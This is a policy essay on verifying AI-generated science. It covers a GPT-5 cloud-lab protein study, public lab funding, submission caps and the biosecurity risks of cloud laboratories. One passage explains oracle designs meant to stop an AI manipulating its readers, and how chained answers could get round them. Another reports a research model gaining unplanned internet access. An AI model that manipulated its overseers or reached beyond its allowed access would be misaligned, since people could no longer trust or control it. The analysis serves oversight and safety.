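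The roadmap treats experiments partly as a burden that AI will reduce. Its plan for magnets counts a tenfold cut in experiments as success, and its plan for biology aims for better models that will let designers "bypass extensive testing". Fewer experiments would be a gain if the models were reliable, but checking their reliability takes experiments. Garimella and colleagues do expect user facilities to supply data for verifying models of magnets. They also praise CASP, a contest in which researchers predict protein structures that others have measured but not yet released. A blind contest is a good independent check because the modellers cannot choose the test or see the answers. But it measures how reliable a model is in general, and any single prediction may still be wrong.

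The Kratsios report is clearer than the roadmap about the need for checking. It calls the Genesis Mission a "science generator" and says the country also needs "a verifier equal in rigor and scale". This verifier would mostly be software that reruns analyses, much like the Replication Engine, along with common standards and prizes for people who replicate or disprove influential papers. The prizes could pay for some laboratory work, but the plan otherwise provides robots and instruments for generating science and mainly computers for verifying it.

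### One plate in a cloud laboratory

Ginkgo Bioworks runs a cloud laboratory in Boston. In a project with OpenAI, the laboratory's robots tested GPT-5's recipes for making proteins without living cells. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, mixes DNA with the contents of broken-open bacteria, and those contents make the protein the DNA encodes. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes the process in enough detail for a reader to follow a single plate through it.

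GPT-5 starts by writing a file that describes a plastic plate with 384 tiny wells. It chooses 78 recipes and assigns each to four wells, which leaves 72 wells for controls and for known amounts of protein. A program then checks the file and rejects designs that use reagents the laboratory does not stock or volumes the machines cannot dispense. GPT-5 produces twice as many designs as the team needs because some will fail this check.

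Other software turns the approved file into instructions for the robots. Ginkgo's staff had written the underlying protocol, so GPT-5 specified what went into each well but not how the robots handled the ingredients. One machine uses sound to move droplets of each ingredient, and others add the DNA and bacterial extract. Each instrument sits on its own cart, and a robotic arm and a track carry the plate from one cart to the next.

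The plate then sits at 30°C, usually for 20 hours. The target protein glows green, so an instrument measures the light from each well and compares it with the light from wells that hold known amounts of the protein. The laboratory sends the results back as a data file, and GPT-5 takes about an hour to analyse them and design new experiments.

When the laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours, which the written protocol alone would not show. From the fourth round on, the laboratory gave GPT-5 the actual incubation times, along with reagent batch numbers and dispensing errors. Anyone trying to repeat the work elsewhere would need the same records, and an automated laboratory can collect them with little extra effort.

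### What GPT-5 and Ginkgo found

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the system tested more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates over six rounds. Smith and colleagues give those figures as totals for the whole project, with 29,527 recipes on 480 plates in the six rounds. Most recipes filled four wells, so the project produced almost 150,000 measurements in six months.

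The best recipe made the green protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, set by Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. The yield was also 27% higher, at 3.04 grams per litre instead of 2.39.

People did much of the work, including choosing the problem and setting the limits within which GPT-5 could design experiments. Eight of Ginkgo's staff prepared and loaded materials or ran experiments by hand, and six monitored the robots remotely. Others made the DNA, the bacterial extract and the protein standards. Early on, wells with identical recipes gave results that varied by more than 40%, and GPT-5 identified this in its notes. Staff then diluted some ingredients, replaced others and tested the new solutions by hand, after which the typical variation fell to 17%. The 40% saving comes from tests in small tubes, which people also did by hand.

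It is unclear how much of the saving was due to GPT-5. By the paper's figures, a litre of the mixture cost about $390 less than Jewett's, and roughly $330 of that came from spending less on bacterial extract and DNA. The standard protocol set the amounts of both, so GPT-5 probably did not choose them, though its recipes had to work with less of each. The rest of the saving per gram came from the higher yield.

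The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when the team changed several things at once. GPT-5 received internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing Jewett's record. Staff had also just switched to a different DNA template and improved the bacterial extract. Testing Jewett's recipe with Ginkgo's new ingredients alongside GPT-5's recipe would have helped separate these effects, but the published comparison uses the figures from Jewett's own paper. Buntz (2026) reports in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that Jewett called the winning recipe "broadly similar" to the earlier one.

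GPT-5 contributed ideas of its own. Before it saw Jewett's paper, it suggested replacing some expensive ingredients with cheaper precursors, a swap that was central to Jewett's savings. It also made few serious mistakes. Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws, and in one of those, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in every well.

The team also tested whether an AI reviewer could pick good experiments in advance. In the first three rounds, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored each design. The best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in two later rounds without scoring. This is weak evidence because much else changed between rounds, but it is consistent with Si and colleagues' finding that scores for untested ideas predict results poorly.

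No outside laboratory appears to have repeated the result. Neither Buntz nor Scientific American mentions a repeat, and every author of the study is a current or former employee of OpenAI or Ginkgo, which paid for it. Ginkgo owns the laboratory and OpenAI owns the model, so the experiment does not count as independent verification, however careful it was. A repeat would be fairly easy, since the paper lists the recipes and the improved mixture is on sale. It would be most useful if it also tested other proteins. When Ginkgo tested one of its recipes on twelve proteins, it detected nine, and only six in amounts large enough to see on a standard gel.

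### Which work suits automation

Green protein was an easy target for robots because every step used small amounts of liquid in standard plates, the recipes differed only in their ingredients and amounts, and results were ready the next day. OpenAI's Joy Jiao told Scientific American that designing the best biology experiment is normally a "hard-hard problem", because a good design is difficult both to produce and to verify. The team chose a glowing protein so that verification would be easy. Its success is therefore little evidence of how the approach would work on questions where it is hard to know what to measure.

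Work with solids is harder to automate. NSF's *Test Bed* (2025), the funding rules for a new network of cloud laboratories, notes that a robot making ceramics may have to weigh and blend powders and then handle hot samples from a furnace. Kratsios reports that scientists can also spend months just getting instruments from different makers to communicate. A test needed only once may be quicker to do by hand than to program. Robots also can't shorten a study that follows patients for ten years.

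Robots are best at repeating an experiment many times, and protocols written as code help replication in the same way as IGoR's standardized protocols. Ginkgo now sells runs in its cloud laboratory to outside researchers from $39. A serious test of an AI candidate would need many runs, though, and someone would have to make the sample and choose the right tests.

But results can depend on the containers that robots use. The cheapest recipe in the GPT-5 study made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in 384-well plates, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture in the plates. A checker who tested only in plates might wrongly conclude that the claimed yield was false. Checkers need to test a claim under the conditions in which it was made, even if that means working by hand.

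### NSF's network

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is paying for the largest public network of cloud laboratories. It first planned to spend up to $100 million on as many as six sites, or "nodes". In July 2026 NSF announced $380 million for 20 teams over four years, an average of $19 million each. The Astera Institute, a science philanthropy, is adding at least $20 million. The nodes cover fields from biology to metals and electronics. Boston University received $20 million (Boston University (2026)), as did Penn State, whose team includes 21 companies and institutions. The University of California, Santa Barbara leads an advanced materials node where scientists will be able to test materials such as stronger composites and longer-lasting medical polymers (Masuda (2026), in *UCSB to Lead National Cloud Laboratory for Advanced Materials*).

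The network will add less capacity than one would expect from its budget. Only organizations that already had instruments could apply, and NSF does not pay for buildings. Nodes can buy some equipment but may also share time on machines they already own, so some of the network's hours could come from instruments that other researchers were using. For those hours, NSF is paying for automation and remote access rather than additional measurements, although a robot that runs an existing machine overnight can still add some.

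Each node's team chose its scientific goals when it applied, and those goals guide its first two years. Nodes have to bring in new users in the third and fourth years, or earlier if their equipment is ready. They recruit these users through workshops and select them through their own reviews. A scientist who wants to check a claim that is outside the node's field or embarrasses a partner may therefore wait two years and then have to persuade the node to take the work.

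The rules do support checking in other ways. NSF expects nodes to pilot-test whether their automated methods are reliable and reproducible, and to analyse failures. Automated experiments must produce detailed reports for later audits. Nodes should also share all their data with each other from the start, including instrument calibrations. These requirements would help catch a faulty robot or a bad analysis at a node, but they do not assign anyone to test claims made elsewhere.

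Astera's contribution, 5% of the money, pays for common data formats and faster publication, and may help verification more than its size suggests. Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues found the A-Lab's errors using only its diffraction patterns, so publishing raw data can let outsiders do some checks without a laboratory. They would still need laboratory time when the data fit a false claim or the sample was not what its makers thought.

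### British programmes

Britain's £81 million Materials Innovation Factory in Liverpool gives researchers automated equipment for making and measuring materials. The government has launched a call for ideas on automated laboratories, which Google DeepMind cites as a good early effort. But the call does not fund any instrument time, so Britain does not yet have anything comparable to NSF's grants.

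The British scheme most relevant to checking comes from ARIA, a public agency that funds high-risk research. In *Why we're exploring AI Scientists*, Rowstron (October 2025) announced that ARIA planned to fund five or six teams for nine months. Each team already had an AI system that could propose hypotheses, run experiments in an automated laboratory and learn from the results. Applicants had to name one problem they were confident their system could solve and one they expected it to struggle with.

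Asking each team to include a likely failure is a good idea. If ARIA publishes every team's results on both problems, readers would know the number of attempts as well as the number of successes. Company announcements rarely report both, so the scheme would give a fairer picture than they do, even with only twelve results from six teams. Because each team picks its own problems, an ambitious team could still do worse than a cautious one with a weaker system.

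Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, also hopes to learn why so many biology experiments fail to replicate. The cause may be natural variation in living things or a condition that nobody recorded. An automated laboratory that logs everything could help distinguish the two. Such logs reveal hidden differences like the varying incubation times at Ginkgo.

However, ARIA's teams run the experiments with their own systems. The agency can compare the results with what the teams promised, but the developers are still testing their own systems unless somebody else repeats the experiments.

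### Renting out public benches

Google DeepMind's proposal to rent out public bench space and instrument time would speed up access to public laboratories. A paying tenant could start work without applying and waiting for the next round.

Renting would put idle instruments to use, and Kratsios wants user fees to pay for new equipment. But at a facility that is already full, each rented hour displaces another user until the fees have paid for more capacity. The likely renters would be companies with plenty of money and thousands of candidates to test. The displaced user could easily be someone who has good reason to doubt an AI company's claim but no budget to check it.

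Renting a bench at a public laboratory also doesn't make a company's results independent by itself. If the company's scientists bring their own samples, choose the tests and take the data home, the laboratory supplies only the room and the machines. For the work to count as an independent check, facility staff would have to do the measurements and publish the results, including the bad ones. A simpler option is to let companies rent time as they like and spend part of the fees on tests that someone else chooses.

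### How much of the capacity is independent?

The public programmes differ in who chooses the work, but none has announced time set aside for checking outsiders' claims.

| | Time set aside for checking others' claims | Who sets priorities | Negative results | Role of AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOE user facilities | None announced | Facilities, with outside reviewers | Mostly up to users | Can apply for time like other users |
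| Genesis Mission and OPAL | None among the topics of the $293 million call | DOE, with outside advisers | Official principle of accepting them | Advise on goals and have partnership agreements |
| NSF's network | None announced, but nodes test their own methods | Each node, under NSF's rules | Nodes share all data with one another | Can take part as companies |
| ARIA's AI Scientist scheme | None announced | ARIA, with teams proposing problems | Rowstron has promised to share findings | Test their own systems |

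The table leaves out the Materials Innovation Factory because Google DeepMind's account covers little more than its cost.

The American principle on negative results comes from a May 2025 executive order on federally funded research. Kratsios lists the acceptance of negative results among the order's requirements. This is a start, but a scientist can accept a negative result without publishing it. Sharing data between NSF's nodes is more useful, though it helps the public only if the nodes also release the data outside the network. NSF and Astera say they want that release to happen quickly.

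The influence of AI developers is easiest to see in the Genesis Mission. There is no evidence that they have steered a laboratory away from a test that could embarrass them. The likelier problem is that they help choose ambitious goals for discovery while nobody with similar influence argues for checking the results. NSF's nodes may face a different pressure after four years, when their grants end and they need other income. AI developers would be obvious customers, and a laboratory that depends on their business might hesitate to publish results that hurt them.

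Funding is similarly unbalanced. DOE's $293 million call and NSF's $380 million, $673 million in total, are mainly for making discoveries and building tools to speed them up. Astera's $20 million makes checking easier but does not pay for specific checks. NIH's $174 million R3PEATS is the main American programme that pays directly for checking, and it covers only biomedical research. Counting all four as verification spending would make the total look about five times as large as it is.

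This distinction is a little unfair to the laboratories. An X-ray instrument measures an outsider's sample just as well as its owner's, so money for discovery also buys equipment that could check results. In an emergency, such as a fast-spreading disease with a doubtful AI-designed treatment, a government could redirect existing machines to test it. But general-purpose capacity tends to go to whoever asks first or makes the most exciting case.

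Reserving some time for checks would not take much money. If NSF had kept 10% of its $380 million for checking outside claims, the $38 million would have paid for about 500 laboratory replications, or roughly 125 a year, at IFP's estimate of $75,000 each. Automated checks might cost less, and checks on difficult materials could cost far more. A panel without ties to the nodes or to AI developers could choose the claims, starting with those that would do the most harm if wrong. The nodes would publish every result and let checkers change a protocol they believed was flawed.

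## Limits on generation: what rules and pauses have achieved

NSF's cloud laboratories don't have to take outside users until their third year, so any time reserved there for checking claims could take years to become available. A rule that reduces the number of incoming claims can take effect much sooner. It can apply when a scientist submits a paper, when an AI answers a question, or when a company trains the AI. Scientific institutions have capped submissions since 2025, so some data on the effects of caps are available. Limits on an AI's answers are mainly theoretical, and pauses in development have lasted only days or weeks.

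### Caps on submissions

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. For 2027, no one may author or coauthor more than five submissions. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them, and the program committee's 99 members could not properly discuss a flood of such papers. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. In early November, STOC's public list had 1,665 papers.

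The cap restrained some people. One author's name appears on five papers in a row on that list, which is exactly the limit. But the total still doubled, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap.

The total may have fallen since, because authors also had to upload a 20- to 30-minute video in which one of them explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, any paper without a video by 16 November counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The video requirement could be a stronger filter than the cap, because somebody who had an AI write five proofs now has to explain all five on camera.

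arXiv, the main site where researchers post papers before peer review, introduced a limit for all submitters on 1 October 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The site received 40,363 submissions in September, compared with 20,569 two years earlier, and the September papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. The limit started at two papers a month, according to the blogger telescoper (2026).

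arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October, the first month under the limit (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). That is 4% more than in September, slightly above the average monthly growth of 3% over the previous two years. One month is too short a test, and the STOC conference may have inflated the figure. STOC required authors to post every submission on arXiv by the 2 November deadline, and its 1,665 papers roughly equal arXiv's whole increase. But many of those authors would have posted their papers anyway, and some did so before October.

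arXiv's limit is also easy to get around. It counts only the person who submits a paper, and telescoper expects large collaborations to take turns. Ten colleagues could post 20 papers a month between them. STOC counts every author, so ten people who put all their names on everything could submit only five papers.

Under an older rule, in force since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section accepts review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them (*Attention Authors* (2025)). This leaves the checking to journals and conferences, which are themselves short of reviewers. Total submissions to arXiv kept rising under this rule too.

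NIH limited grant applications after some researchers used AI tools to submit more than 40 in a single round. Starting with the 25 September 2025 deadline, each lead researcher may submit up to six a year, not counting applications for training and conference grants. NIH (2025) expected the cap to affect relatively few people. It also stopped considering an application to be the applicant's original ideas if AI had substantially developed it.

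NIH still reviewed a record 33,640 applications for its May 2026 round and already had more than 35,000 for January 2027, before the small-business deadlines. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) does not give a cause for the increase, so AI may explain only part of it. Three reviewers still write a critique of every application, but most panels now discuss only 30 to 35% of applications, instead of about half. The cap was therefore not enough to keep NIH from cutting back on review.

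The figures from ICLR, the machine learning conference discussed earlier, are a little more encouraging. For 2027, it limits each author to 20 papers, only one of which may lack an author with the record to qualify as a reviewer. The first limit hardly matters, since ICLR reports that fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded 20 papers the year before. The second affects more people. About 20% of the 2026 submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and about 40% of those, or about 8% of all submissions, came from authors with several such papers. The rule would have removed fewer than that, because each author could keep one.

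Submissions to ICLR tripled in a year from 20,000 to 60,000, by STOC's count. Arbuzov and colleagues found that only 40,458 of the 2027 papers received reviews. About a third therefore dropped out before review, compared with the roughly 6% that their growth figure implies for the year before. This increase is the best sign that stricter entry rules have saved reviewers work. But the 60,000 may include papers that authors registered and never finished, and organizers reject some papers without review for reasons unrelated to the caps. Reviewers still faced more than twice as many papers as in 2026.

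### Why the totals kept rising

A cap on papers per author removes only the papers above the limit. Suppose a field has 10,000 authors, of whom 100 write ten papers each and the rest write one. They produce 10,900 papers, and a cap of five removes 500 of them, or less than 5%. If AI then helps everyone else write two papers instead of one, the total under the cap rises to 20,300, and no one else reaches the limit.

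NIH and ICLR both aimed their caps at the most prolific people. The caps stop one person from overwhelming a committee, but they don't limit growth in submissions from everyone else. ICLR's organizers write that even 20 papers is not a reasonable number and that they could have defended a much lower limit. They were reluctant to impose one at short notice because junior researchers can't always control which papers their supervisors expect to co-author.

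Caps could matter more if AI keeps making papers easier to write. In the example, a cap of five limits the 10,000 authors to 50,000 papers, even if each could produce 1,000. Once everyone has reached the limit, the total can grow only as fast as the number of authors. A cap can therefore slow growth, and in the formal model, only slower growth has a lasting effect. The cap works only if an AI can't count as an extra author, and STOC requires all listed authors to be human.

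### Rewarding fewer papers

Another approach lets researchers write as much as they like but limits how much of it hiring committees consider. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes such a proposal from a group of theoretical computer science faculty. Committees would consider at most three works completed from July 2026 onward, chosen by the candidate, plus any number of earlier ones. They would also test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for instance by asking them to explain the mathematics at a blackboard.

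Similar rules already exist in Europe. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts describes hiring committees that ask for three papers, and notes that German and Dutch research funders also judge applicants on a few selected publications. Every committee Huiberts has sat on used the three-paper format, but only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did, so the practice is far from universal.

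Ignoring a candidate's fourth paper removes one reason to write it. In the terms of the model by You and colleagues, this reduces the reward for volume without anyone having to police submissions. But a candidate could still have an AI attempt 300 problems and present the three best results, so the number of attempts behind a success matters here as well. Testing candidates' understanding is better protection, since few people could explain three proofs they had merely selected from an AI's output.

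The July 2026 cut-off also helps established researchers. Someone with thirty papers from before that date can submit them all, while someone starting a doctorate now can never submit more than three. The faculty group probably did not want to penalize people for work they had already done, but the advantage will last for years.

### Restricting an oracle's answers

A submission cap limits what people do with an AI's output. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) considers limiting the output itself, and proposes two designs to prevent an oracle from using its answers to manipulate the people who read them.

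In the low-bandwidth design, the AI chooses from a short list of answers that people have written in advance. Its reward depends on how well the chosen answer turns out, and it is designed to maximize only the reward for the current question, so it has no incentive to plan across several questions. A choice among k options conveys at most log₂ k bits of information, or 4 bits for 16 options, which leaves very little room for a persuasive lie.

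This design is safe only if every option on the list is safe. If chemists ask which of their own 16 molecules to test first, a hostile AI can at worst waste a test on the least promising one, unless one of the 16 is dangerous and the AI picks it. The design therefore suits laboratories that need help prioritizing candidates they already have. It is of little use for inventing new ones, because a choice among 16 options carries only 4 bits of information. Specifying a protein 100 amino acids long takes about 432 bits, since each position can hold any of 20 amino acids.

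This is also why the number of questions matters. If users let the AI specify a protein through a series of 4-bit answers, they would have the whole design after 109 questions, and the limit on each answer would have protected them very little. A laboratory could instead limit its questions to match its testing capacity. If it can test 200 candidates a month, it would request only 200, and no backlog would form. The laboratory would have to resist requesting 2,000 and choosing the most attractive.

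The other design is the counterfactual oracle. Before anyone reads an answer, a random draw decides whether to hide it, which might happen 1% of the time. When the answer is hidden, an automatic system later compares it with what happened and rewards the AI for accuracy. When people read the answer, the AI gets no reward. It therefore has a reason to answer as though nobody will read what it writes, and nothing to gain by manipulating anyone.

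This works well for questions whose answers will become known anyway, such as next month's rainfall or the outcome of a drug trial that is already under way. It is harder with designs for new molecules, because to score a hidden design, a laboratory has to make and test it without any person having looked at it, which is a reckless way to handle an unknown substance. It also takes up testing capacity. With 1,000 questions and a 1% chance of hiding each answer, the laboratory has to run about ten tests to produce ten rewards, and the AI learns nothing from the other 990 questions.

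Neither design makes the AI more knowledgeable. A 4-bit answer or a counterfactual one can still contain an honest mistake, so users need to check the answers that matter. Armstrong and O'Rorke's argument is also theoretical and assumes that developers can make an AI care about exactly the reward they specify. If the AI learned a different aim in training, it may have a reason to manipulate people even when it receives no reward.

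The practical obstacle to restricting an AI's answers is low demand. Scientists use systems such as Co-Scientist because they produce long, detailed proposals, and few would pay for an AI that can only pick an item from a list. Restricting answers seems most realistic for narrow, high-stakes uses, where losing the detail matters less.

### Pausing development

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), Axios reported. It also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

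Those are useful changes, but the pauses did little to relieve laboratories or reviewers, and OpenAI never meant them to. A pause in training delays the next model, but existing models can keep producing candidates. OpenAI posted its 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October, five days after the second pause ended. Even freezing all growth in AI output for eleven days would have a small effect. If claims double every six months, as in the earlier worked example, such a freeze would leave about 4% fewer claims than otherwise.

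The pauses show that a leading developer can stop at short notice for a specific reason, but they are not evidence that it would stop for months because laboratories had fallen behind, or that its competitors would stop too. A company that pauses alone bears all the losses from the delay, while others can use the time to catch up.

A company that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors, which gives companies a reason to want outside help. In July 2026, leading figures at AI companies asked for government help with tools to pace AI development. A shared pace would remove much of the competitive penalty, provided each company could confirm that the others were keeping to it. It would also benefit the companies already in front, because slowing everyone equally preserves their lead, so governments should not leave the terms to the companies.

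Omer Reingold, a theoretical computer scientist, doubts that such measures can preserve the way researchers work now. *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning* (Reingold, 2026) compares mathematicians' reactions to AI with the stages of grief. The hope that the laboratories will pause, or that slightly different rules at conferences and journals will be enough, is "bargaining". Reingold still thinks it is important to push back against the companies and deal with the strain on publishing, but objects to using these steps as a substitute for deeper change.

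### When waiting is the better policy

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) work out when a society should adopt a powerful technology slowly. In their model, the new technology improves faster than the old one but may cause a disaster. If it does, every sector that has adopted the new technology suffers damage, and some cannot switch back to the old one.

A simplified case shows why irreversibility matters. Suppose using a new product this year brings benefits worth 10 but has a 10% chance of doing permanent damage worth 200, and people will know by next year whether the product is harmful. The expected loss from starting now is 20, which exceeds the gain of 10, so it is better to wait. If people could withdraw the product and limit the damage to 20, the expected loss would be 2, and starting now would be better.

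In the full model, people learn gradually. They begin with a probability μ₀ that the technology will cause a disaster. If it is going to, the disaster arrives at an average rate of λ a year. After t years without one, the probability has fallen to

μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (1 − μ₀ + μ₀e^(−λt))

With μ₀ at 20% and λ at 0.2, the probability falls to 8.4% after five years without a disaster and 3.3% after ten. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do least harm, and to speed up as confidence grows.

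Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption when the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's power. Unregulated firms adopt too quickly if other people bear part of the harm. A uniform rule, such as the same tax on every use, helps but generally isn't enough because the risks differ between sectors.

The model is about using a technology, so it supports limits on use more directly than limits on generation. An AI can design a thousand drugs without exposing any patients to them. The model implies that society should be most cautious when a candidate becomes hard to recall. A company can withdraw a faulty alloy at some cost, but an engineered microbe may be impossible to recall after its release, so under the model society should adopt the microbe much more slowly.

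Acemoglu and Lensman's treatment of learning is less suited to laboratory science. In their basic model, waiting is informative because any danger would eventually become apparent. But nobody learns anything about an untested molecule by leaving it in a freezer. In the lab, delay helps only if somebody uses the time to run tests, and better tests would shorten the delay needed. The results also depend on the probabilities and damages that the user enters, so the model shows that slow adoption can be optimal but not that AI meets the conditions.

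### What limits cost

A limit keeps out some good work. Before review, ICLR 2026's organizers rejected a quarter of the papers that had no qualified reviewer among their authors. They accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by program committee members. If the committee members' acceptance rate was 30%, a cap that removed 100 papers at random from the group without a qualified reviewer would lose about 11 acceptable ones. The organizers acknowledge that many papers in this group were excellent.

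In practice, the loss should be smaller than that, because an author who may submit only one paper will usually choose the best. This works for finished papers, which authors know well, but it would work less well for untested candidates, whose quality is hard to judge in advance.

A candidate that no laboratory has time to test has little immediate use. Suppose 5% of candidates are good and a laboratory can test 200 a month. If it picks them at random, it finds about ten good ones, whether it has 500 or 1,000 to choose from that month. A cap that halved the pool from 1,000 to 500 would make no difference until the laboratory could test more than 500 a month or got better at choosing. As testing and selection improve, a cap would cause the laboratory to miss more good candidates, which is a reason to review the cap regularly.

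Restricted work can also move elsewhere. After arXiv restricted review and position papers in computer science, the Stanford Digital Repository invited the university's authors to deposit theirs there. That does no harm, because Stanford doesn't vouch for the papers, but readers will still come across them. An AI developer's limits on its model's answers would be even easier to avoid, since users could switch to another company's model or run an open one on their own computers. If one country imposed the limits, the work could continue in another.

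A limit holds better when it controls access to something people can't get elsewhere. A scientist who has used up their six NIH applications has no other funder of that size to turn to. Control over drug approval is likewise much harder to escape than control over generation, because a company can design a drug anywhere but needs the local regulator's approval to sell it in a given market.

These rules often burden newcomers more than established researchers. A beginner with two good papers can submit both to ICLR only by finding a qualified co-author for one of them. ICLR's organizers admit that this tempts senior people to trade "gift authorships" on papers they did not work on, and that the rules may hurt junior researchers with a backlog of good papers. STOC no longer hides authors' names from reviewers, which could help famous authors. NIH's cap is fairer in this respect because it affects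 only people who submit more than six applications a year.

Supporters of limits can answer some of these objections by noting that a bad limit is easy to change, while a funder that builds the wrong laboratory has fewer options. The STOC committee calls its policies experiments, and authors can request exceptions. ICLR plans to share data on the results.

The other main advantage of limits is that they can take effect quickly. arXiv announced its limit on the day it took effect, and NIH's cap applied about eight weeks after an official signed it. Judging by the figures from both, a quick rule can be too loose to do much, but a tighter and more selective one would be valuable in an emergency. If a laboratory finds a hidden danger in one of a generator's candidates, buyers and regulators can stop accepting the others the same day, long before anyone could test them all.

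## How testing laboratories could add to the risk

Unlike a cap on submissions, a testing laboratory might give people a new way to cause harm. A malicious customer could use it to run experiments they lack the skill or equipment to do themselves, and an AI developer could use the results to train a more capable model. Cheaper tests could also attract so many extra candidates that the queue stays as long as before.

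### What a malicious customer could gain

Making a biological or chemical weapon takes practical skill as well as written knowledge. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) counts this hands-on "tacit knowledge" among the main historical safeguards against catastrophic misuse. A cloud laboratory supplies the machines and some of that skill to people who have neither.

In *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, written for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025) conclude that a cloud laboratory could help with the development and testing stages of a weapons programme. A government without advanced laboratories could do more research than its own staff could manage, and a small group would need fewer trained people. Making an agent in quantity and turning it into a weapon would still be very hard, and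 they think it highly unlikely that a cloud laboratory could produce military quantities undetected. Customers also need laboratory experience to set up an experiment well and to see where it might fail.

Only a handful of organizations sell cloud laboratory time to outside biologists. An April 2025 survey by RAND, an American research institute, identified 15 organizations with cloud laboratories worldwide, and most seem to run them for their own use. Setting up a new experiment usually means working with the provider's staff, who can ask what it is for.

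Cloud laboratories also handle a narrow range of work. They are best at protocols that fit an established set of operations, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a recent example, AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. Its demonstrations covered only DNA and similar molecules, with no cells or animals. People built the laboratory, prepared the ingredients and stepped in when equipment failed. Turner points out that the AutoDNA study neither establishes that novices could do dangerous work there nor measures how much help they would get.

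This reply is good for now but may not hold for long. NSF is paying 20 teams to build its network, which is more than RAND counted worldwide, although only some of the teams work in biology. Ginkgo's $39 runs have also made price less of a barrier.

Contract research organizations, whose staff run experiments for clients, can already do more varied work than robots. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity nonprofit, covers both in a new programme that Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) announced in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. Covering both seems sensible because rules for robots alone would leave out the more flexible service.

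### Why export controls fit poorly

Governments have mainly relied on export controls to keep weapons-related goods and technology from those who might misuse them. The 43 participants in the Australia Group, an informal body that includes every EU country, agree on common lists of pathogens, toxins, chemicals and equipment whose export needs a licence.

Brockmann and colleagues follow an experiment through a cloud laboratory to see where these controls apply. A customer who sends a listed pathogen to a laboratory outside the EU may need a licence, as with any other shipment. But if the laboratory supplies the materials and returns only data, it is much less clear whether a licence is needed. Much of what a cloud laboratory produces could count as basic scientific research, which is exempt. Countries also disagree about whether letting a foreign customer use controlled software through a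 website is an export.

Prosecution is also difficult because many countries require proof that the exporter intended to break the rules. Automation helps a little because the laboratory records every step, and investigators can use those records afterwards. Stopping an experiment before it starts requires checks by the laboratory itself.

### Checks on customers, experiments and records

Rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA offer a model for checking customers. The Center for Health Security's *Compliance Table for Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* summarizes the 2024 American framework. When an order contained a worrying sequence, the seller had to confirm that the customer belonged to a legitimate institution and had a legitimate need for the sequence, and ask whether the customer would pass the material on. Brockmann and colleagues doubt that a cloud laboratory could always verify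 such answers, and expect the checks to hinder a small group more than a government.

Customer checks do not reveal whether a legitimate customer is asking for a dangerous experiment. Detecting that requires a review of the protocol before the robots start. AutoDNA runs its instrument code in a simulation first, which can catch mistakes such as taking a measurement before the sample is in the machine. The program that rejected some of GPT-5's plates at Ginkgo performed a similar check. But as James Zou writes in a commentary that Turner quotes, "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." A dangerous experiment can pass both checks if the machines are able to run it.

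*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) proposes automating part of the review. Software would detect any protocol that makes DNA or RNA and send it for screening. The screening would check what a sequence does as well as what it resembles, because AI can design sequences unlike those of known pathogens.

People could not review 36,000 recipes one at a time, but they could review the limits on the experiments. Ginkgo's staff set limits within which GPT-5 designed its experiments. A biosecurity reviewer could approve such limits once and let software stop anything outside them. The software would still raise some false alarms. If a laboratory received 10,000 requests a year and the software wrongly flagged 2% of them, staff would have to investigate 200 harmless requests.

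Good records show who requested an experiment, who approved it and what the machines did. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends thorough logs and audits along with authorization for each experiment. Logs can't stop the first bad request, but an auditor can use them to connect several requests that each looked harmless.

### Who has to use them

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a roadmap published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), reports that screening at the point where a digital design becomes a physical experiment was still largely voluntary in July 2026. It also describes proposals for customer checks and a security consortium of cloud laboratories, modelled on the way DNA sellers already regulate themselves.

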